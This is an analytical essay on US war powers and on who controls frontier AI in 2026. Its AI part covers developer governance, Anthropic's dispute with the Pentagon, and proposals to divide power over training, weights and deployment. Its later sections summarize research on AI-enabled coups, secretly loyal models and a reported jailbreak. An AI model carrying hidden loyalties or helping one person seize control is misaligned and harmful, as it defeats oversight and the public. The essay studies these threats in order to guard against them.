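John Yoo, a law professor who worked in Bush's Justice Department, makes the best-known case for broad presidential war powers. He argues that in the eighteenth century, to "declare" war meant to announce a legal state of war, not to decide whether to fight. English kings started wars and Parliament restrained them by refusing money, and Yoo believes the American Constitution kept that arrangement. In his view, Congress can refuse to pay for a war or impeach the president, but it cannot manage the fighting. A 2002 memorandum that Yoo helped write extended this argument, concluding that Congress could no more regulate the interrogation of enemy fighters than it could direct troops on a battlefield. The department withdrew the memorandum two years later.

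The comparison with the king is the weak point in Yoo's argument. The Constitution gave Congress several of the king's military powers, including the power to raise armies and make rules for them. Even if a president may start a war alone, Congress might still have the power to limit how he conducts it.

Prakash's work shows that someone can accept the removal claim and reject the command claim. He thinks the executive power includes control over officials who carry out the law, but that the Constitution gave most powers over war to Congress. His argument depends on reading the commander-in-chief title narrowly, so that the president must obey statutes on the conduct of war. The difficulty with this reading is that it would let Congress choose a battalion's targets by statute, even though the drafters of 1787 wanted one person to direct campaigns.

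In a two-part study from 2008, David Barron and Martin Lederman, also law professors, looked instead at what presidents had done. They found that presidents before the Korean War almost never claimed a right to defy statutes on the conduct of war. Even Abraham Lincoln, who enlarged the army without authority in 1861 while Congress was away, asked it to approve his actions afterwards. Claims that Congress could not regulate a campaign became common only after 1950. Barron and Lederman do think Congress cannot put someone other than the president at the top of the chain of command, as it came close to doing with Grant.

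Their argument depends on long practice being good evidence of what the Constitution means. Critics can reply that presidents may obey a law without conceding that they must, and that early Congresses rarely told commanders how to fight. Presidents also often avoid openly defying a law by reading it narrowly, as Trump did in May 2026 when he wrote that hostilities with Iran had ended. Still, this record makes it hard to defend a broad claim of command power as the original understanding. The record better fits a narrower rule under which Congress may limit what the forces do but may not give command of them to anyone but the president.

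### Which divisions would survive

The two claims would affect the main statutory divisions differently. The right-hand column assumes the broad form of the command claim.

| Division | If the president may dismiss and direct every executive official | If no statute may limit command |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's control of money | Survives | Survives, because the Constitution itself requires an appropriation |
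| 60-day limit on hostilities | Survives | Falls |
| Separate chains for preparing and commanding forces | Survives, since both already answer to the president | Congress could organise the services but not fix the route of orders |
| Civilian custody of weapons | Survives on paper, but the president can dismiss the custodians | Probably falls if the president orders a release |
| Ban on using soldiers as police | Survives | Falls wherever the president's own powers cover the mission |
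| Governors' command of the National Guard | Survives, because governors are not federal officials | Survives until a lawful call-up |
| Findings for covert action | Survives | The duty to notify Congress could fall |
| Waiting period for the Secretary of Defense | Probably survives, because it limits appointment, not dismissal | Open to challenge |

The removal claim would do the most to weaken a separate custodian. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president dismiss a commissioner only for the same three faults that allowed the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member. A new commission with that protection would probably be unconstitutional today. Sotomayor listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the old commission's regulation of civilian nuclear power, among the agencies the ruling affects.

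Congress could still divide authority through procedure. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority, before a commission can act. Suppose a five-member commission holds a weapon and needs four votes to release it. If the president dismisses two members who object, the other three cannot release it, and the president needs the Senate to confirm a replacement. If the weapon could instead be released unless the commission objected, dismissing those two members would allow its release. The rule would not stop a president who could order the release directly, as the 1946 act allowed.

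### Replacing the people who could refuse

Most officers and officials do not have a commission's protection. A president can often leave a division of authority in place and change who holds the posts. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each depot officer has a one-in-ten chance of going along with an unlawful plan. A president who kept replacing the officer would have a better-than-even chance of finding a willing one within seven appointments. In practice it would probably take fewer, since the president would not choose at random. But each dismissal takes time and may alert Congress or the press.

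In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, less than halfway through a four-year term. The law allowed this because the chairman "serves at the pleasure of the President" (Just Security, *How the Pentagon Personnel Firings Threaten Our Apolitical Military*). Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed the head of the Navy at the same time as the top Army and Air Force lawyers. He said he did not want the lawyers to be roadblocks to a commander in chief's orders.

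CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* counted at least 20 generals, admirals and civilian leaders who had been dismissed or had left under Hegseth. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigned on 31 August 2026 (Scribner, 2026, *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth*). In October, while the administration was considering new operations against Iran, Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the military's most senior planner. *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) reports that the reason was unclear and that Sylvia's predecessor had also been pushed out, after months of clashes with Hegseth.

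These dismissals do not prove that Hegseth wanted officers who would follow unlawful orders. Civilian control would mean little if a president could not remove a general, and Truman was right to insist on that power when he dismissed MacArthur. The lawyers' dismissal is the most worrying, because their job includes telling commanders when an order is illegal. Officers who keep their posts may also learn to give advice that won't get them dismissed. Task & Purpose reported that one lawmaker raised this danger at a congressional hearing on the dismissal of General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff.

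In *10 U.S.C. § 1161*, which critics sometimes cite as forbidding such dismissals, "dismiss" means expelling an officer from the service and does not cover removing a general from a post. The statute allows the armed forces to dismiss a commissioned officer only through a court-martial or, in wartime, on the president's order. Brookings' *Does the president have the power to fire or punish military officers* explains that Congress introduced the rule after the Civil War.

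The president can end a general's career without using section 1161, because three- and four-star ranks normally belong to the job, not the person. An officer who loses such a post usually has about 60 days to find another or retire, and otherwise drops to a lower rank. Another statute bars Defense Department officials from interfering with the independent advice of the services' top lawyers, but does not expressly protect the lawyers' jobs.

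The removal claim could also threaten section 1161. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), a case about a naval cadet engineer, the Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of the rule and let Congress restrict the removal of some inferior officers. The majority in *Slaughter* did not discuss *Perkins*. Congress has a further argument when the officers are military, because the Constitution lets it make rules for the armed forces. *Statutory Framework for Congressional Management of DOD General and Flag Officers* (Vassalotti and Plagakis, 2026) describes how Congress already sets generals' and admirals' duties and pay and caps their numbers.

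Promotions are more tightly regulated than dismissals. In June 2026 newspapers reported that Hegseth had personally removed up to nine officers from the Navy's list of new admirals. The acting Navy secretary had already certified that the nine were qualified. Just Security's *Can the Secretary of Defense Remove Admirals from a Promotion List?* (2026) distinguishes this from dismissing a serving admiral, because statutes and the Pentagon's own rules limit the Secretary's power over promotion lists. The law lets the president strike an officer from an approved list, but how far a Secretary may use that power is open to dispute.

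Congress has mostly considered making dismissals and promotion decisions more visible. According to the Congressional Research Service, one version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would require notice to Congress within five days when a general or admiral leaves a post early, and a detailed justification within 30 days. POGO's *Increasing Oversight of the Relief of Military Leaders* notes that members of both parties have challenged the dismissals. Just Security's *How Congress Can Regulate Military Promotions After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) recommends tighter rules on removing names from promotion lists and on delaying promotions. The Senate has a stronger power because it must confirm permanent replacements for the most senior posts. Its Democratic majority can refuse them from January 2027, though deputies can often fill a vacancy for a while.

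### Who can sue

A federal court will decide whether a president broke the law only if the person suing can show "standing", meaning a particular injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy.

The cases that reached the Supreme Court had obvious plaintiffs: the owners of a ship and of steel mills, a prisoner facing trial, and officials who had lost their jobs. States can sue when a president takes command of their National Guard. But if a president ignored section 163 and told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to command troops directly, there would be no obvious plaintiff. The order would break a central rule of the two-chain system, but nobody would lose property, liberty or a job. A colonel could disobey and argue at a court-martial that the order was unlawful, but would risk prison.

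Members of Congress rarely have standing either. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Supreme Court held that individual members usually cannot sue over a loss of power that Congress as a whole has suffered. In 1999 Bill Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, past the 60-day limit, and 31 members of the House sued. They lost on appeal because they could still have tried to stop the campaign by voting.

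Soldiers have a more personal stake, but that may not be enough for a court to hear their case. Captain Nathan Smith sued in 2016, arguing that Congress had not authorised the war against the Islamic State. A judge ruled that Smith had no standing, partly because he supported the war and his orders had not harmed him. The judge also thought the elected branches should resolve the dispute.

A general who loses a post also has a weak case, because judges seldom interfere with military assignments. An officer whom the Secretary strikes from a promotion list may have a stronger one. Just Security's analysis of the Navy list argues that the removal was probably an "agency action", which courts can often review. Many other violations never reach a judge because they are secret or the operation ends before anyone can sue.

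Prosecution does not require a private plaintiff, but the Supreme Court made it harder in *Trump v. United States* (2024), which gave former presidents at least presumptive immunity for official acts. Mirasola, in *Domestic Military Deployments After Trump v. United States*, expects courts to extend this immunity to violations of the laws against using soldiers as police or sending them to polling places. Subordinates may still face charges, though the government could argue that they share the president's immunity. Mirasola thinks this gives soldiers a strong incentive to obey an order with a plausible legal basis, even if it is criminal. He proposes that Congress repeal some of its broad grants of power or refuse to fund domestic deployments, since neither step requires a plaintiff with standing.

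## Who holds these powers over frontier AI in 2026

Presidents and Congress argue over the statutes that divide military command, but few such statutes exist for frontier AI. Executives at a handful of companies decide what to train, who can access the weights and when to release a model, mostly under rules they wrote themselves. The Trump administration tried to overrule one of these companies twice in 2026. In February it demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drop two limits on military use. In June it sought tighter restrictions instead, ordering Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its two most capable models, and the company switched both models off for everyone.

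### Inside a developer

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that tie precautions to a model's measured abilities. For example, staff test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the results are worrying, the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model.

The chief executive usually makes the final decision on releasing a frontier model. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a group of employees makes a recommendation, and then the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board can reverse that decision. In 2025, Anthropic's policy gave the decision to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its "responsible scaling officer", then Jared Kaplan, both of whom are co-founders. They had to inform the board but did not need its consent.

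These frameworks contain much less about who may start a training run. A board is most likely to consider a run as a spending decision, well before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

Companies guard the weights more closely. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that no employee could access the weights of its most capable models without a second person's approval. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Unlike the two officers in the dual-key arrangement for allied missiles, both employees answer to the same chief executive. Anthropic did not design these measures to stop sophisticated insiders. Cloud companies also have some physical control, because Claude runs on servers that Amazon and Google own (Gates, 2026, *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic*).

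Suppose a chief executive secretly uses an unreleased model for a private scheme. Checks that apply before a public release may never take place. The engineers who run the model could object, but the chief executive can reassign them. The board could dismiss the chief executive if it found out in time.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock with very different voting rights.

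| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
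| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to keep the company to its stated purpose of developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They choose most of the board that supervises chief executive Dario Amodei, much as the Senate has a say in who becomes Secretary of Defense. They have no direct vote on training runs, access to the weights or releases. The trust's original design also gave trustees advance notice of certain important board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This notice would help only if a dangerous decision reached the board.

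Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust despite its majority. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The founders lose their 50.1% if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

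Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders who own enough shares can sue to enforce that duty, so a person harmed by a model could not sue on that basis.

### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has controlled OpenAI's business since a restructuring in October 2025. It owned about 26% of the company then, slightly less than Microsoft did, but it appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time.

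The Foundation's safety and security committee can also stop the release of a model, which Anthropic's trust cannot do. OpenAI accepted this power in commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to be satisfied with the restructuring, so it would be harder to drop than an ordinary company policy.

The committee is not very independent, because the boards of the Foundation and the company had almost the same members when the restructuring took effect. The published arrangements also don't require its approval before a training run begins. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board with full legal authority over a chief executive may still be unable to exercise that authority if the staff and investors side with the executive.

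### Two limits in a Pentagon contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" terms. On 24 February he gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it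 a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security. He might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Amazon and Google are military contractors, so the ban, taken literally, could have cut Claude off from the computers it runs on. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the ban.

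Within hours OpenAI had its own deal with the Pentagon. Altman said it included prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force. Gates quotes him as saying that the department already "reflects them in law and policy". Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater".

### Whether a supplier may limit lawful operations

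Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, Congress and the courts decide what soldiers may lawfully do, and the president decides what they should do within the law. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, also objected that an officer under missile attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits.

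Amodei replied that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do with data about Americans. He added that Anthropic would help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

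The government's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic. The department could get the terms it wanted from another company, and Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, accepted that it was free to do so. Government lawyers answered that contractors might still bring Claude into military systems, but Lin found no sign that this concern was a reason for the designation when it was made.

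The word "lawful" also restricts the department less than it seems to, because in practice the department's own lawyers decide whether an operation is lawful. They did so when they told troops in Los Angeles that crowd control fell under an exception. But Anthropic's limits have a similar weakness, because nobody elected the people who wrote them and the company can drop them at any time.

Anthropic's "veto" also rested mostly on a written promise. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down once the department or a contractor has a copy of Claude on classified systems. Michael at first told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which kept custody of its stored bombs, Anthropic had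 already handed over the model.

It had, however, trained the model. If Claude has learned to refuse a kind of task, the refusal goes wherever the weights go.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while section 4713 of Title 41 covers manipulation by "any person". Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

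| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Suspends Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the Title 10 designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Leaves the Title 41 designation in force during the case |
| 27 August | District court in California | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upholds the Title 41 designation, two to one |
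| 13 October | Appeals court in Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that a company which argues openly about contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. The department had skipped steps the law required, including seriously considering milder measures. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

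The D.C. Circuit majority saw the same dispute differently in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that the department could not be sure the model would work when needed. He also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

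The refusals are weaker evidence than that summary suggests. Lin examined one of them, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security work. But nobody can fully predict what a large model will do, and that uncertainty clearly mattered to the majority. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as saying at the May hearing, "This is a fundamental black box." The difficulty is that this reasoning applies to every developer's models, as the government conceded in California.

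The government therefore lost on one designation and won on the other, which still keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain. After one of Lin's rulings, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation is narrower than Hegseth first announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that, for the Title 10 version, the Justice Department told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

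Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon may have a legal reason to exclude a developer that trains a model to refuse certain military tasks.

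### Claude in the Iran war

The United States attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, while the military was still using Claude. Claude reportedly ran inside Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir to help officers find and choose targets. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and had said that a human makes the final decision. His lack of knowledge fits the evidence in the California case that Anthropic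 can't see how the military uses its models, which means the company could not check whether the department was keeping to the two limits.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) describes this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

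The letter was an export-control directive that cited "national security authorities". The main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the executive restrict the transfer of sensitive technology. Under export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which explains why the order covered Anthropic's staff. It is debatable whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the user receives answers and not the weights. But a company is unlikely to get a quick court ruling, because the act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies.

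According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which an attacker could also use to find flaws to exploit. Anthropic answered that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only minor, known flaws, that rival models could find them too, and that no developer can yet block every jailbreak. It wrote that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

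Almost all of this comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to play down the danger. Officials may have had classified evidence that they could not put in a letter. Even so, they took a widely used product off the market in one evening with a single letter and without a prior hearing. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so under a statute with a clear and fair procedure.

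Anthropic disclosed no end date for the directive. By 17 November the testing company Artificial Analysis was ranking a successor, Fable 5.2, as the best model available, so customers were without a Fable model for about five months at most, and perhaps much less. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation and advised developers to consider how they would check users' nationality.

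On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a federal AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. A president can create such a body without Congress, but it can use only the powers the law already gives the president and the agencies involved.

### Divided by statute, by contract or not at all

| Power | Who holds it | What divides it |
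|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | The developer's executives | Nothing outside the company |
| Paying for it | Investors, business partners and customers | Contracts |
| Custody of the weights | The developer, cloud companies, and the military for its own copies | Contracts and company security rules; export law for transfers to foreigners |
| Releasing a model | The developer's chief executive | Statutes that let governments restrict or withdraw a model; at OpenAI, also a committee's power to stop a release |
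| Using a model inside the company | The developer's chief executive | Almost nothing; some duties to report |
| Using a model in war | The president and the Defense Department | Statutes on the use of force; contracts with developers |

The statutes mostly apply after the developer has acted. No US federal law requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. In the European Union, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of the most capable models since August 2026, and can ask them to withdraw a model from the European market.

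Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Like the American law on covert action, these rules give officials information but no veto. A developer that keeps its best model for its own use therefore faces fewer outside checks than one that sells it to the public.

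## Dividing authority over training, weights and deployment

In the United States, the chief executive of a frontier developer can legally train a model, keep its weights and use it inside the company without anyone else's consent. Researchers have published several proposals to divide these powers among more people. Some borrow from military law, most often from the rules on nuclear weapons and the soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders.

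### Keeping AI from obeying one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed case that AI could enable a coup. It warns that leaders could replace the people a coup normally needs with AI systems that obey only them, that developers could give models a hidden loyalty, and that a few people could keep the strongest AI abilities in planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves. Its scenarios assume AI far more capable than the models of April 2025.

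Forethought wants separate teams at each stage of development to guard against hidden loyalties. A chief executive who has replaced most of the company's researchers with AI systems that follow orders could tell them to make the next model secretly loyal. That model could help train its successor in the same way, and a later one might run military robots. If different people control the training data, the training run and the testing, the chief executive has to corrupt or deceive each of them. Forethought wants human teams to keep these separate roles even after AI can do all the research. It also suggests requiring several people's permission before anyone uses a model without its usual refusals. The rules would have to bind senior executives, whom Forethought considers the most dangerous insiders.

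The aim for autonomous weapons is to prevent any single person from commanding enough of them to take over a country. In one design, each junior officer directs a small group of machines, so a general can use a large force only through human subordinates. In another, a large group can act together, but only on orders several people have approved. Bigger changes to the machines' objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

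The limit on how much of the force each commander can direct might have to be low. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that a plotter might need only 10% of the machines if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A plot on that scale would need five commanders if each could direct 2% of the force, but only one if each could direct 10%.

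Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It replies that neither a company nor a government can change a contract between them without the other's consent, and that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance. The second point is plausible but hard to test.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

American soldiers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want the government to require the same of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They call an agent that would break the law for its user an "AI henchman". The threat of prosecution that restrains human subordinates would not restrain such an agent. A tax agency could use such agents to pick the president's opponents for audits without leaving a record of the decision.

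Under O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's proposal, Congress would pay for government AI agents only if the agents followed a core set of laws, including the Constitution and criminal law. Before using an agent, an agency would have to show in a specified test that the agent follows these laws. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan feel most strongly about agents used in surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing and prisons. The law now places duties only on persons, so they would also have it treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights.

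Someone would still have to decide what the law requires in a doubtful case. In Los Angeles, the Defense Department told troops that crowd control was lawful, and an AI agent trained to accept the department's advice would have done crowd control too. A president might also object that Congress was intruding on the executive's authority to interpret the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good answers to that objection but want them to be "airtight" because the Supreme Court is sympathetic to presidential power.

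### One government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how the US government should run frontier AI development if it took full control, but takes no position on whether it should. Under the proposal, Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with binding authority. The project would need a supermajority of the board to begin a large training run, to move on from its main phase, to use the model internally, and to give the model access to more systems or data. The president could order a halt alone, and junior staff could trigger a short pause, but none of them could move the project forward alone. One team would audit the project's safety work and another would estimate the risk of catastrophe. The project would also plan for an attempted coup by its own members.

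Most of the precedents are nuclear. The Interim Committee of 1945 could only advise the president about the atomic bomb, and the four physicists who advised the committee were not full members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of weapons plants, has up to five members, no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a body with more authority than either of these, and considers the closest model to be the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for reactors.

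After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the members of such a board at will, so the supermajority requirement would protect the board's veto better than any limit on dismissals.

Forethought prefers to avoid a single AI project unless other dangers require one, partly because it would leave no rival developer with the skill to check the project's models for hidden loyalties. In a later post, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Forethought expects that a government would design such a project during a crisis and favour whatever plan already existed. It recommends writing a plan now that includes shared boards, outside audits and expiry dates.

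### Reviewers and supervisors inside companies

*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes that a company's employees test a new model and write a report, and that an independent board then decide whether the company may use the model internally. The board would also specify who could use the model and for what. Its members could be outside experts or, as models became more important to national security, government officials.

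A board needs sound information to decide well. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) notes that OpenAI's board relied on a safety advisory group to learn about dangers, and that under the rules at the time the chief executive appointed this group after consulting the board. Caputo suggested that the board ratify the appointments, that the reviewers be protected from dismissal, and that a separate fund pay for their work. He modelled these proposals on agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. *Slaughter* has since ended the protection from dismissal at that commission, but a company can still protect its own reviewers.

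*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervisor that the company does not pay directly and cannot dismiss. All participating developers would instead pay into a fund for the supervisors. A supervisor could stop a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set level of ability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a test environment. Developers could agree to this by contract before any legislature acted. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI, but Rosenbacke and colleagues object that these evaluators could warn but not stop anything. Three of the paper's four authors disclose an interest in the idea because they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

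### Six military divisions and their AI counterparts

Several of these authors use military precedents. *AI Behind Closed Doors* cites the US Air Force's dual-control rules for nuclear weapons as a model for access to AI. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain each promised not to use the atomic bomb without the other's consent. Its later post cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024 and the scientists who supported the 1946 act that put atomic energy under civilian control.

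The table goes further than these authors do. Its comparisons with the two American chains of command, the Mutiny Acts, covert-action findings, the Secretary of Defense's waiting period and the Posse Comitatus Act are untested inferences from the military history.

| Military division | AI counterpart | Who would hold the power | Law needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The services prepare forces and combatant commands direct them | One team trains models and another deploys them | Two team heads whom only the company's board can dismiss | Company rules at first, then a licence condition |
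| A civilian agency keeps the bombs | A separate holder keeps the weights | A custodian whom the chief executive cannot dismiss | A contract, or a statute for a public custodian |
| Military law expires unless Parliament renews it | A licence to train the most capable models expires | A regulator, under a law that also expires | A licensing statute |
| The president signs and reports findings | An executive signs and reports each major approval | The executive decides; a regulator and legislators receive the report | A reporting statute |
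| Career officers wait before becoming Secretary of Defense | People wait before moving between a developer and its regulator | The legislature, which can grant exceptions | An ethics statute and terms in employment contracts |
| Soldiers may not act as police | Agencies may not use certain AI systems on people at home | The legislature writes the exceptions and courts enforce the ban | A statute that lets people sue |

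The board would have to appoint and dismiss the heads of the training and deployment teams, because a chief executive in charge of both could overrule either. The head of deployment could not retrain a model, and the head of training could not release one, even for use inside the company. A company can adopt such a rule quickly, but it can drop it just as quickly. The rule would be harder to drop if the company promised a state attorney general to keep it, as OpenAI did with its safety committee's power to stop a release.

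A separate custodian would work best for models that few people are using, because a model with millions of customers has to run on thousands of machines. Unreleased models and versions without the usual restrictions can stay in one place. A cloud company could hold them, but it wants the developer's business. A federal agency could hold them, but the president could probably dismiss its head. Requiring two custodians to agree, one from the developer and one from the regulator, would be safer. Neither side could dismiss the other's custodian, as with the dual keys for allied missiles. A statute that took custody away from an unwilling owner might require the government to pay compensation.

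If every model shut down when a licence expired, hospitals and banks would lose tools they rely on, and the legislature would probably renew the licence whatever the developer had done. If expiry instead stopped the developer only from starting large training runs and releasing new models, its customers would barely notice at first.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose expiry dates for individual AI agents in any organisation. Each agent would have a named owner and a stated purpose, and would stop on a set date unless someone renewed it. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. A seller of control tools commissioned the survey, so they treat the figure as rough.

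For signed approvals, Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the company record, before anyone acts, who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The supervisor would read the full record and the public would see a summary. California already requires summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that they are quarterly. Staff could therefore use a dangerous model for weeks before the state heard about it. A rule based on covert-action findings would require notice before internal use began and ban approvals after the fact.

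The notice would also have to list who has access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that people inside a company could use an advanced model to develop biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. Whoever receives the notice would need technical staff to interpret it.

The Pentagon's waiting period applies only to people leaving the military. An AI rule would have to cover moves in both directions between inspector and developer, because an inspector who hopes to join a developer has as much reason to be lenient as one who has just left one. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a gap between supervising and working for a developer, though they admit that the people able to supervise have often worked for a developer or will later. A ten-year wait would be far too long, because it would exclude nearly everyone who has ever worked at OpenAI, which was founded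 in 2015. A year or two seems more workable, with exceptions for named people.

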